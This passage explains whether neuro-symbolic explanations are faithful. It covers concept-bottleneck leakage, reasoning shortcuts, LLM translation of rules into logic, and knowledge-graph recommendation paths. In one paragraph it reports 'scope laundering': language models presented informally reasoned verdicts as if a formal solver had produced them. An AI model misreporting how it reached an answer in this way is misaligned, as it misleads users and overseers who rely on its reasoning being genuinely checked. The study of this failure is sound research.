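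*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two published measures of leakage. The first is how much more information a symbol's score carries about the output than the symbol's true value does. The second is how much more information two symbols' scores carry about each other than their true values do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first measure and 0.012 on the second. A probabilistic version called ProbCBM had the most leakage, at 0.108 and 0.041. These figures come from a single training run of each design.

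A design called ECBM had the lowest leakage scores, 0.002 and zero, but only because it predicts the output from the image rather than from its symbols. It resembles the industrial press that stopped in direct response to the picture and used its rule to fill in the log. So a low leakage score is reassuring only if the output depends on the symbols. A low score also doesn't establish what the symbols mean, since *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that symbols can misrepresent the input without any leakage.

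A developer can also penalize leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for information about the output class in the symbols' scores. Early in training, the scores for "athletic performance" differed clearly between three classes, but they nearly merged as the penalty took effect and the symbol became more accurate. The penalty also reduced the information that symbols carried about each other, although it did not target this directly. According to the paper, an output layer that is too simple for its task can itself cause leakage, because the front end then puts some of the missing computation into the scores. Choosing a linear layer because it is easy to read can therefore cause leakage if the task needs a more complex layer.

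### When the system learns its rules too

Even without leakage, a system that learns its symbols and the rules in its output layer can get both wrong and still answer correctly, because the errors cancel out. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. The term excludes harmless renaming, as when the front end calls every 3 "7" and the rules treat "7" as 3.

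In the paper's main example, the system takes two handwritten digits and classifies their sum as odd or even. The training set contains every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The front end can learn to output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, and the output layer can learn to subtract the second symbol from the first, where a result of 0 means "even" and 1 means "odd".

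| Digits | Correct answer | Symbols | Difference | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | Even | 0 and 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 and 5 | Even | 1 and 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 and 2 | Odd | 1 and 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Odd | 0 and 1 | −1 | No |

The first three answers are right and the last is wrong. The learned rule works only with the wrong symbols. Given the true digits 3 and 5, it would produce −2, which means neither "even" nor "odd".

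For the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with the correct rule fixed and about 100,000 with a learned rule. Both figures appear too low. With the rule fixed, a front end that reads each digit separately can map even digits to even and odd to odd in 3³ × 2² = 108 ways, or even to odd and odd to even in 2³ × 3² = 72 ways. One of these 180 valid readings is correct, and the other 179 are shortcuts. With a learned rule, a front end that outputs only 0 and 1 uses four of the 25 possible pairs of symbols. The rule can give either answer for the other 21, so about two million rules (2²¹) work with this front end alone.

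Bortolotti and colleagues then tested whether systems learn such shortcuts. None of the systems had symbol labels, so the researchers matched each learned symbol to the true one it resembled most. To test the rules, they applied them to the true digits. These are the F1 scores for the odd-or-even task, out of 100:

| System | Output | Symbols | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, correct rule supplied | 99 | 43 | Not learned |
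| DeepProbLog variant that learns its rules | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90 | 9 | 54 |

A rule score near 50 is no better than chance. When the task was instead to give the sum itself, the same kind of concept bottleneck model scored 98 for outputs, 99 for symbols and 100 for rules. That task leaves no joint shortcuts in this setup. A model can therefore learn symbols and rules together, but only if the task determines what both must be.

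Labelling every symbol lets the output layer learn from correct digits, but it doesn't determine how the layer treats combinations that never occur in training. If training omits the 25 ordered pairs of digits (out of 100) that have an even digit followed by an odd one, a rule can assign "odd" or "even" to each of them without making a training error. About 34 million rules (2²⁵) therefore fit the data, even with a perfect front end. Under one of the wrong rules, the sum is odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even. Correlated symbols cause a similar ambiguity. If every bird with black wings in the training set also has a black tail, the output layer can rely on either.

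In the experiment, a concept bottleneck model trained without symbol labels had an output score of 99 on the kinds of digit pairs it had seen and 1 on the missing kind. Labelling all the symbols raised the score on the missing pairs only to 40. Training the output layer directly on true digits and their correct answers, without symbol labels, left that score at 1, but combining the two methods raised it to 97. Even then, the learned rules scored only 69 when the researchers applied them to the true digits in the missing pairs, and this score varied widely between runs. Writing the rule by hand removes the uncertainty about the rule, but DeepProbLog had the correct rule from the start and still scored only 43 on its symbols.

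## Errors when language models translate text into logic

Writing rules by hand is practical for a press or a simple driving task, but many rules already exist as long texts, such as contracts, statutes and company policies. A large language model can translate these texts into logical formulas, a process called autoformalization. A program called a solver then derives the answer from the formulas, and the system offers the derivation as its explanation. Here a neural network writes the rules as well as supplying the symbols, so the rules can be wrong too.

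Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, all from 2023, are early systems that use a language model to translate text into logic. Logic-LM also returns the solver's error messages to the model so that it can revise its formulas (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, 2026). This helps with formulas that the solver cannot read, but a readable formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

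Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, now sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that uses this design to compare a chatbot's answers with a formal version of a customer's policy. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised that the service would explain why statements are accurate "in a verifiable way". In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the service's general release, AWS advertised up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. That figure is for the final verdicts, which can be right even when a formula is wrong.

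*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes another system, which translates the written instructions for an AI agent into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. A separate program then enforces those rules while the agent works. If the translation is wrong, this program will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

### A reversed rule

Suppose a site has the rule "No visitor enters unless escorted", which means that every visitor who enters is escorted. Most of these systems translate into first-order logic or something close to it. In this notation, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The correct translation is

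∀x (Visitor(x) ∧ Enters(x) → Escorted(x)).

A faulty translation swaps two of the predicates, so that every escorted visitor enters:

∀x (Visitor(x) ∧ Escorted(x) → Enters(x)).

Ana is a visitor with an escort and Ben is a visitor without one. The solver gives these answers:

| Question | Correct rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ana enter? | Unknown | Yes |
| Does Ben enter? | No | Unknown |

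Under the correct rule, the derivation for Ben assumes that Ben enters. As a visitor who enters, Ben would have an escort, which contradicts the facts, so Ben does not enter. Under the reversed rule, every escorted visitor enters. Ana is an escorted visitor, so Ana enters. Both derivations are valid, so a proof checker would accept both.

If the site uses the reversed rule to check its entry log, it will not flag Ben for walking in alone. It will report a violation if Ana stays in the car park, with an explanation that is easy to follow and faithful to what the solver did: Ana is an escorted visitor, every escorted visitor enters, and Ana did not enter. Labelled examples of visitors and escorts would not help, because the rule connecting the symbols can be wrong even when each symbol means exactly what its name indicates.

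### Kinds of translation error

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey from October, splits the task into choosing a vocabulary and writing a formula with it. It also points out that a formula conveys little without the intended meaning of each symbol and the background facts that the solver may use. Errors can occur in any of these parts, and the visitor rule can illustrate most of them.

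| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing quantifier | "Some visitor who enters is escorted" | The solver concludes nothing about Ben |
| Reversed condition | "Every escorted visitor enters" | The solver concludes that Ana enters |
| One predicate under two names | The rule uses "Escorted", the facts use "HasEscort" | The solver cannot connect Ben's missing escort with the rule |
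| Invented premise | "Every visitor is escorted" | The solver assumes an escort for any visitor whose status is unknown |
| Missing background fact | Nothing records that contractors count as visitors | The rule does not apply to a contractor |

People as well as models make mistakes with quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, found such mistakes in the instructions for annotators of MALLS, a collection of sentences paired with formulas. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the instructions allow a formula meaning that some turtle has a shell and can swim. They also allow one meaning that there is something which, if it is a turtle, has a shell and can swim. In logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a single chair makes the second formula true.

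Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, counted several kinds of error that Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, made when translating three sets of logic problems. On ProofWriter, 28.6% of its translations left out "for every" in a general rule, so the solver never applied the rule to anyone. On ProverQA, 30.9% turned "one or the other but not both" into an ordinary "or". On ProntoQA, 8.2% gave one concept two names. If a translation uses "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, a person hardly notices, but the solver treats them as unrelated.

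The most detailed classification comes from mathematics. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 2,000 faulty translations into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and defines 28 categories of error in three groups. Semantic errors change the mathematical content, through its logic, objects or concepts. Constraint errors misstate the conditions, such as the permitted values of a variable, the premises or the conclusion. Implementation errors occur when Lean computes something other than what the notation suggests, as when 3 − 5 equals 0 because the numbers are natural numbers. When an error fits several categories, a priority order assigns it to one, usually the most specific. The reversed visitor rule would be a semantic error in the logical structure, while invented and missing assumptions would be constraint errors in the premises.

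It can be hard to see when a formula refers to the wrong objects. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem about buying at least 550 donuts, sold only in dozens at $7.49 a dozen. The cheapest purchase is 46 dozen, for $344.54. A specialized model correctly required the number of donuts to be at least 550 and a multiple of 12, but it multiplied $7.49 by the number of donuts instead of the number of dozens, which would make the minimum cost $4,134.48.

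In legal texts, the hardest question is often which unstated assumptions to add. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether a clause in a confidentiality agreement entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). When a model translated a clause requiring the parties to return all materials on request, it added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement.

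Another clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This does not strictly entail that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might reasonably assume that the agreement states it, but a solver can use that assumption only if someone adds it. When the researchers relabelled the examples by this strict standard, 71 that had counted as entailed became neutral. Their two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, so what counts as an error in this kind of translation is partly a matter of judgement.

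### How often models make these errors

Measuring error rates requires correct formulas to compare with, and the standard collections contain many mistakes. In June 2026, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 entries of FOLIO, whose formulas experts wrote, and 100 entries of MALLS, which GPT-4 generated and people had supposedly checked. About 42% of the formulas in each sample were wrong. Correcting them changed the models' error rates considerably:

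| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.1% | 25.8% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.5% | 41.5% | 47.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.6% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 32.0% |

Some of the improvement may come from the corrected vocabulary that the models also received. The corrected figures still include sentences with more than one defensible translation, which made up 17.8% of the FOLIO sample and 51% of the MALLS sample. On the unambiguous sentences, Gemma's error rate fell to 17.3% for FOLIO and 6.1% for MALLS.

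Part of the remaining difficulty is the length of the texts. FOLIO combines single-sentence conclusions with stories of about six sentences, and a story counts as correct only if every sentence is. In the 2025 study by Brunello and colleagues, which tested single sentences, OpenAI's o3-mini mistranslated 6% of textbook exercises and 20% of sentences from FOLIO. If errors are independent, a 20% error rate per sentence gives a six-sentence story a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of being entirely correct. Under the same assumption, a policy with 100 rules, each with a 1% chance of error, would have about a 37% chance of being free of errors.

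These tests give the model the vocabulary in advance. According to the October survey, no existing work directly evaluates how well models choose a vocabulary, although a system that starts from plain text must choose its own. The choice affects what the solver can derive. For example, "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula with a single predicate, "PassedSomeExam", which is accurate but cannot record which exam anyone passed.

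The contract study tested the whole pipeline, including the choice of vocabulary. When Z3, a widely used solver, determined the answers, 25.5% were wrong with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.7% with GPT-OSS-120B, 51.7% with Qwen2.5-72B and 54.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's pipeline did worse than answering "neutral" every time, which would have been wrong in 52% of cases. One reason is that 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs were still unusable after three rounds of correction, compared with none of Claude's.

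Wang and colleagues also asked each model to work out for itself what the solver would conclude from the formulas. Claude's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 83.0%, but the models often reported a definite verdict when running the solver gave "neutral". The researchers call this scope laundering, and its rate ranged from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% without invalid inputs). In these cases, the model had evidently reasoned informally and presented the result as formal. A reader who sees formulas followed by a verdict cannot tell whether a solver produced the verdict, so a developer who offers the formulas as an explanation needs to run the solver and show its output.

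Translation can also reduce accuracy. Before any further training, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 78.5% of ProverQA problems when it answered directly, but on only 53.3% when it translated them for a solver. After it was trained to imitate a larger model, translation was more accurate than direct answering on ProofWriter (91.0% against 85.5%), but not on the other two datasets.

The models in these tests are small or no longer the newest, and the best current ones probably make fewer mistakes. Models also make errors when translating mathematics. In August 2025, StepFun-Formalizer-32B's translations matched the reference for only 40.5% of the problems in FormalMATH-Lite and 26.7% of those in ProverBench, though the automatic check can miss equivalent statements. These figures don't support assuming that a translation is correct because the solver accepted it.

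### Comparing a translation with a reference

If a correct formula exists and uses the same vocabulary as the model's formula, a solver can compare the two by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. For the two visitor rules, Ben entering alone is such a situation. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

Some researchers instead use a score that gives partial credit. The logical equivalence score introduced with MALLS treats each predicate as true or false and measures the share of combinations in which two formulas agree. The two visitor rules agree in six of the eight combinations, so the reversed rule would get 0.75 if each predicate were matched with itself. But according to the October survey, the score uses whichever pairing of the predicates gives the highest agreement. Pairing "enters" in one formula with "escorted" in the other makes the two rules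 identical, so the reversed rule gets a perfect 1. The score also ignores the difference between "every" and "some".

Another shortcut is to compare only the final answers. Nobody has to write reference formulas, but a wrong formula can give the right answer. For an employee without an escort, both visitor rules give "unknown", so a test about employees would not reveal the reversal. Conversely, when the researchers who corrected FOLIO ran a solver on its original formulas, the result differed from the published label in 18% of cases.

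Someone who uses one of these systems on a new contract has no reference formula, since they would not need the translation if they had one.

### Back-translation and the roundtrip check

In back-translation, a model turns the formula back into English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original text. This check does not need a reference translation. However, *FormalRx* argues that back-translation can hide errors from the first translation, making a wrong formula appear consistent with its source. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also found in *KELPS* that translating formal statements back into ordinary language failed to preserve their meaning, so they graded the formal statements directly.

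The reversed visitor rule shows how this can happen. The formula means "Every escorted visitor enters", which is an odd rule. A language model translating it back into English might write "Visitors must have an escort to enter", because sites normally require that. The English would then match the original even though the formula is wrong. A simple program that replaces each logical symbol with fixed words would avoid this particular problem by producing a clumsy but accurate sentence, such as "For any x, if x is a visitor and x is escorted, then x enters".

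In April 2026, Amrollahi and colleagues proposed adding a third step to the process of translating a rule into logic and then back into English. In the added step, a model translates that English into logic again, without access to the earlier steps. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model judges which step went wrong first, and the system repeats that step and the later ones, up to three times. The researchers tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code.

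| Rules | Model | Formulas agree before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

When Claude judged GPT-5.2's translations, agreement rose further, to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

These figures measure whether the two formulas agree, not whether the first is accurate, because the equivalence check doesn't use the original text. If the second and third steps are perfect, the formulas agree whatever mistake the first step made. For example, a model would pass if it reversed the visitor rule, correctly described the result as "every escorted visitor enters", and correctly translated that sentence into logic. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, giving the example of a condition that the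 first step drops and that is therefore missing from the third step's input.

Repair can raise agreement without improving the translation. Claude's judge attributed the error to the third step in more than half of the repairs, and redoing that step changes only the second formula, which is used only for the check. Only 25% of the repairs to traffic rules and 32% of those to wildlife rules revised the formula that a system would use.

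There is some evidence that agreement is still informative. One of the researchers, who did not know the results of the check, compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two groups, and it suggests that most failures are false alarms. In a larger automatic comparison after repair, a small language model judged whether each back-translation was unrelated to the original rule or conflicted with it. It found one of these problems in 9% to 24% of the passing rules and 14% to 45% of the failing ones, depending on the rules and the model.

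The roundtrip and ordinary back-translation catch different mistakes, so it makes sense to use both. If the model describes the reversed visitor rule accurately, comparing the description with the original text exposes the error, but the roundtrip passes. The comparison finds nothing wrong if the model silently corrects the rule while describing it, but the two formulas then disagree. Neither check helps if the model misinterprets the text the same way at every step. Rules with exceptions, such as those using "unless", were among those the system could not repair, because the English version often restated the exception positively and the next translation inverted it.

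A language model can also check a formula directly against the text. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Gemma wrongly rejected only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas, which makes it useful for deciding what people should review first. In a simulation with an error-free reviewer, using Gemma's corrections and review order brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of the entries. Reviewing the original entries in random order would have required checking 76% of them. At most about 3% of the formulas Gemma approved were wrong.

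### Right answers from symbols that are not in the input

Wrong symbols can also make a system look better than it is. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where a network reports symbols that do not appear to be in the input but lead the program to the correct answer. Stein and colleagues found this in networks trained with hybrid frameworks such as Scallop, and used prompted models, including Google's Gemini, for comparison, although the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes it as a failure of prompted language models.

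In one test, CLUTRR, a system must work out how people in a short story are related. In one example, Gemini extracted the relationships correctly, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer. The network trained with Scallop wrongly identified Benjamin as Timothy's son, and the program then reached the correct answer. In an ordinary reasoning shortcut, correct symbols would also give the right answer, but here the program was incomplete and could reach it only with a wrong symbol.

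The researchers looked at cases in which the trained network was right and Gemini was wrong. The trained network had the correct symbols in none of these cases on CLUTRR, 16% on a task that identifies plants from their leaves, and 14% on CLEVR, which asks questions about pictures of simple objects. These percentages do not measure how often the network invents symbols overall, since the researchers chose only cases where Gemini had failed. On the leaf task, most of the people the researchers asked disagreed with the network about the leaf's edge and shape. They hardly agreed with one another about its texture, probably because the photographs did not show it clearly enough.

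Language models that translate text can face the same incentive if developers select translations by whether they lead to the right answer. PROOFFOL, a training collection described in the October survey, keeps GPT-4o's formulas only when the solver's verdict matches the known label. This filter removes many bad translations, but it keeps any wrong formula that happens to give the right verdict and discards a correct translation if the problem depends on an unstated background fact.

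### Who can check the formal version

A person can in principle read the formulas and correct them, but reading logic accurately usually takes considerable mathematical training, according to the 2025 study of single sentences. Trained people also make mistakes. Experts wrote FOLIO's formulas, and the two later reviewers found that more than two in five of the entries they checked were wrong. The reviewers, who had both studied logic, initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO's entries and 7% of those from MALLS.

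The amount of material also makes translations hard to check. The vocabulary for the Texas statutes has close to 200 predicates, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider checking such translations by hand impractical at scale. People may also be less careful with output that looks formal. In the contract study, Wang and colleagues warn that users may treat symbolic output as infallible even though it depends on a translation that can be wrong.

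For a single question, checking the answer is often easier than checking the formulas. Anyone who works at the site knows that an escorted visitor does not have to enter, and can see that the answer about Ana is wrong without reading any logic. Checking the formulas becomes worthwhile when a system will use the same rules thousands of times, as with a company policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that customers should test the rules separately from the translation of questions and answers. An expert can approve the rules once, but the system has to translate every new conversation, and nobody checks those translations one by one.

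A plain-language description of what the rules do can help people who don't read logic. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that works out which requests a cloud-computing policy allows and summarizes them in readable form. In a user study, the summaries raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. Participants were checking the consequences of the formal rules rather than the formulas. Amazon's service similarly generates scenarios for customers to judge. For the visitor rule, a scenario in which Ben enters without an escort would expose the reversal.

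AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced that the service can also identify the changes a policy needs to pass a customer's tests. However, several different rules may pass the same tests, so a customer who tests only employees could still end up with the reversed visitor rule.

Wang and colleagues suggest a narrower task for legal experts. When the verdict is "neutral", the solver could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and a lawyer could decide whether to accept them. For the clause about the purpose of a disclosure, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states that purpose.

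## Whether knowledge-graph paths show the real reason for an answer

A knowledge graph already stores its facts in a formal language, so a system that uses one can explain an answer with a chain of facts, without first translating any text into rules. Film recommendation is a common example. Suppose a streaming service's graph records that Maya watched Alien, that Ridley Scott directed Alien, and that Scott also directed Blade Runner, which Maya has not seen. These facts form a path:

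Maya – watched – Alien – directed by – Ridley Scott – directed – Blade Runner

The service turns the path into a sentence by filling in the blanks in a fixed text, called a template. In *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2022) divide a path into the parts that fill the blanks: the user's past choice, the new product, and whatever connects them. Maya might read, "We recommend Blade Runner because you watched Alien, also directed by Ridley Scott."

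The graph supports the three facts in this sentence, but it doesn't support the word "because". All three could be true even if the service chose Blade Runner for another reason, such as its popularity among people with similar viewing histories.

### Three ways to match a film with a path

In some systems, the path search itself selects the film. A path language model treats entities and relations as words and predicts them one at a time, starting with "Maya, watched" and continuing until it reaches a new film. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2024) presents one such model, PEARLM, which ranks the finished paths by the average probability of their steps and recommends the films at the ends of the best ones. A film's rank depends on its path, so the path can be faithful to the search. But the path does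 not explain why the network gave Ridley Scott a higher probability than science fiction as the next step, just as a pipeline's trace does not explain how the front end produced its symbols.

Other systems score films and paths separately, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns for each user, film and relation. One of them, PGPR, trains an agent by trial and error to walk through the graph from a user to films the user might like. According to Balloccu and colleagues (2022), such systems sort the films by predicted relevance and then show, for each film, the path the agent is most likely to follow.

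Suppose Blade Runner has a relevance score of 0.92 and The Martian, another Ridley Scott film, has 0.88. Maya sees the path through Ridley Scott, but a similar path leads to The Martian, so the path doesn't explain why Blade Runner ranked first. Pla Karidi and Pitoura (2024), in *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders*, call PGPR's paths intrinsic, meaning that they come from the recommendation process itself. That is accurate for how the agent reached the film, but not for how the film was ranked.

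A system can also look for a path after it has ranked the films. *X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026) describes a recommender that scores each film by combining its embedding with the user's. For the less popular half of the films, it then searches the graph for a short path from the user to the film. If it finds none, it tries a shared genre, then a link between films that the same people rated, and finally inserts a placeholder edge. A language model turns the result into a two-sentence explanation. For popular films, the system does not look for a path, and the language model relies on what it learned in training.

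A path found this way cannot show how the system chose the film, even if the path is true. Such paths are also easy to find. The graph has only 18 genres and the average user has rated about 165 films, so a shared genre could connect most users to almost any film, including those the system ranked last.

Rajpurohit and Patel scored the explanations partly on length, sentence structure and certain keywords. A small language model scored 0.97 on 16 cases and a larger one scored 0.94, although the small model was more likely to invent facts.

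### Four tests of a path

Researchers use "faithful" and "fidelity" for several different properties of paths, so it helps to separate the tests.

| Test | How to run it on Maya's path |
|---|---|
| Every edge exists | Look up the three facts in the graph |
| The path reaches the item | Check that the path starts at Maya and ends at Blade Runner |
| The system used the path | Check in the program whether the path affected the choice of Blade Runner |
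| Removing the path changes the output | Delete the fact that Scott directed Blade Runner, run the system again and see whether the film moves down the list |

Any true path from Maya to Blade Runner passes the first two tests, even if someone finds it by hand a week later. Faithfulness depends on whether the system used the path and whether removing it changes the output, and these two tests can give different results. If a system adds up evidence from many paths, it may use the one through Ridley Scott and still rank Blade Runner first without it, because science fiction also connects the film to Alien. Removing a path can also change the output when the system never used it. If the system relearns its embeddings after the deletion, Blade Runner's score may change because the film has one fewer connection.

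The result also depends on the system's design. If a path language model can only follow edges in the graph, deleting Scott's link to Blade Runner rules out Maya's path, and the model can recommend the film only through another path. In a system that scores films separately, the film's relevance score stays the same after the deletion, as long as the agent can still reach the film another way and the embeddings don't change.

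X-KGRank's graph has no directors, so Maya's path would probably go through a genre. Deleting that genre from the explanation graph would change the explanation but not the recommendation. Deleting Maya's rating of Alien and retraining the system might change the recommendation, because the ranking model learns from ratings. If it did, that would be evidence that watching Alien mattered, but not that the genre did.

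### The 2023 replication

Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact*, searched leading conferences and journals for recommenders that produce knowledge-graph paths. They found seven and could rerun only three: PGPR, UCPR and CAFE. Three of the others came without source code, and the fourth needed an online database that no longer existed. They tested these three on films and music.

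One of their measures, called fidelity, is the share of recommended items for which the system has a path. It corresponds to the second test and does not measure whether the path influenced the choice.

| System | Films, top 10 | Films, top 100 | Music, top 10 | Music, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGPR | 100% | 78% | 98% | 15% |
| UCPR | 61% | 7% | 99% | 35% |
| CAFE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

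The low figures are more informative than the high ones. UCPR had no path to show for 39% of its top ten films, so something else must have put those films on the list. CAFE's perfect score means less, because CAFE adjusts how widely it searches to the length of the list. None of the measures tested whether removing a path changed the recommendation.

The systems also explained their recommendations very differently. On films, CAFE's explanations relied on the same few past choices, while PGPR's drew on many past choices but used few kinds of connection. The two systems recommended films about equally well, so recommendation quality gives no reason to prefer either style of explanation.

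### Paths with invented edges

Path language models can fail even the first test. PLM, the earliest recommender of this kind, has separate outputs for entities and relations, but nothing forces it to follow the graph. It might, for example, produce the false edge "Johnny Depp starred in Interstellar". In a 2024 study, Balloccu and colleagues rebuilt PLM, whose code was not public, and measured the share of paths with no false edges. On films, the share was 58% after one step, 35% after two and 6% after three. On music, it was 65%, 24% and 10%.

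Their remedy is constrained decoding. At each step, the system looks up which continuations exist in the graph and gives all others a probability of zero. After "Alien, directed by", only "Ridley Scott" remains. They scored the quality of recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the films a user went on to watch were nearer the top of the list.

| System, on films | Paths without false edges | Recommendation quality |
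|---|---|---|
| PLM | 6% | 0.27 |
| PLM, constrained | 100% | 0.27 |
| PEARLM, unconstrained | 11% | 0.45 |
| PEARLM | 100% | 0.44 |

Constrained decoding makes paths true. But the systems recommended films about equally well when most of their paths were false, so the facts in the middle of a path seem to have little effect on which film is chosen. One possible reason is that the network's input when it predicts the last film is the whole path, including Maya's name. Its prediction of Blade Runner could depend on her name and not on Ridley Scott. Average quality can't show whether the middle facts matter, because individual users may have received different films. A better test would be to replace Ridley Scott with another director in the unconstrained system and see whether it still predicts Blade Runner.

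People have trouble noticing false paths. The researchers showed explanations to 164 participants and told about half of them that some explanations might contain errors. Among participants who weren't warned, 33.3% identified errors in false paths and 10.7% reported errors in accurate ones. Among those who were warned, 13.3% identified errors in false paths and 22.0% reported errors in accurate ones, so they were more likely to object to a true path than to a false one. On a scale from 1 to 3, unwarned participants rated false paths 2.00 for transparency, compared with 1.66 for a plain "because you watched" sentence, but they trusted the false paths less (1.51 compared with 1.67).

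### Designs meant to be faithful, and designs meant to be readable

Neural logic reasoning tries to make the stated reasons part of the calculation. Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, present LOGER, a shopping recommender that learns how much weight to give to rules about connections in the graph. It ranks a product by

score = embedding score + α · rule score,

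where α is a number that the developer chooses. A separate network then generates paths that follow the rules most important to that user.

The rules affect the ranking, both directly and by helping to train the embeddings, but they may not decide it. With α = 0.1, a product with an embedding score of 0.9 and a rule score of 0.5 gets 0.95. It ranks above a product with an embedding score of 0.8 and a rule score of 0.9, which gets 0.89. The explanation for the first product would still cite a rule, even though the second product has the higher rule score.

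To measure faithfulness, Zhu and colleagues compared the mix of rules in the explanations with the mix in each user's past behavior. For mobile phones, the difference was 0.47 for LOGER and 0.56 for PGPR, where 0 means identical mixes. They also asked 20 people to rank the systems by how well their paths matched a user's history. Both measures test how well explanations match past behavior. A program could get a perfect score on the first by copying the mix of rules from each user's history, without any access to the recommender.

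These systems are now several years old, but the gap in testing remains. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) still describes fidelity to the recommender's actual decision process as underexplored, because most research concerns persuasiveness, clarity or satisfaction. (Its own "paths" are a mathematical device for calculating how much each input contributed, not chains in a graph.)

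Much of the other work selects paths that people will find more helpful. In *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2022) reorder recommendations and their paths to favor recent viewing, well-known entities and varied kinds of explanation. *PAGSL* (2026), which recommends scholars to one another, learns which edges matter to a prediction but discards paths through very common entities. In one example, it drops connections through "Statistics" and keeps those through "Internet of Things". The connections it keeps are more informative to a scholar, but if the prediction depended mainly on the shared interest in statistics, the system has discarded the real reason.

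Shortening explanations can also change the reasons they give. Pla Karidi and Pitoura merge the paths for several recommendations into one small graph. In their example, merging reduces three paths with 13 edges to a graph with 6. The original path to the film Eternity and a Day runs through Landscape in the Mist, another user, The Travelling Players and the genre "drama". The merged graph reaches it through Ulysses' Gaze, the director Theo Angelopoulos, The Beekeeper and "drama", a route the recommender did not give as its reason for that film. Their method can also create paths for recommenders that produce none.

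Even a true, specific path can be inconsistent with the user's preferences, a problem that *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) addresses. For example, a path may link a recommendation to *Alien* because Maya watched it, even though she hated it.

In a few systems, the quality of the path influences the recommendation. According to the survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026), HKGAT reorders its top ten items by how interpretable their paths are. A path could therefore be the reason *Blade Runner* moved from third place to first, but not the reason it reached the top ten.

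### Scrambling the whole graph

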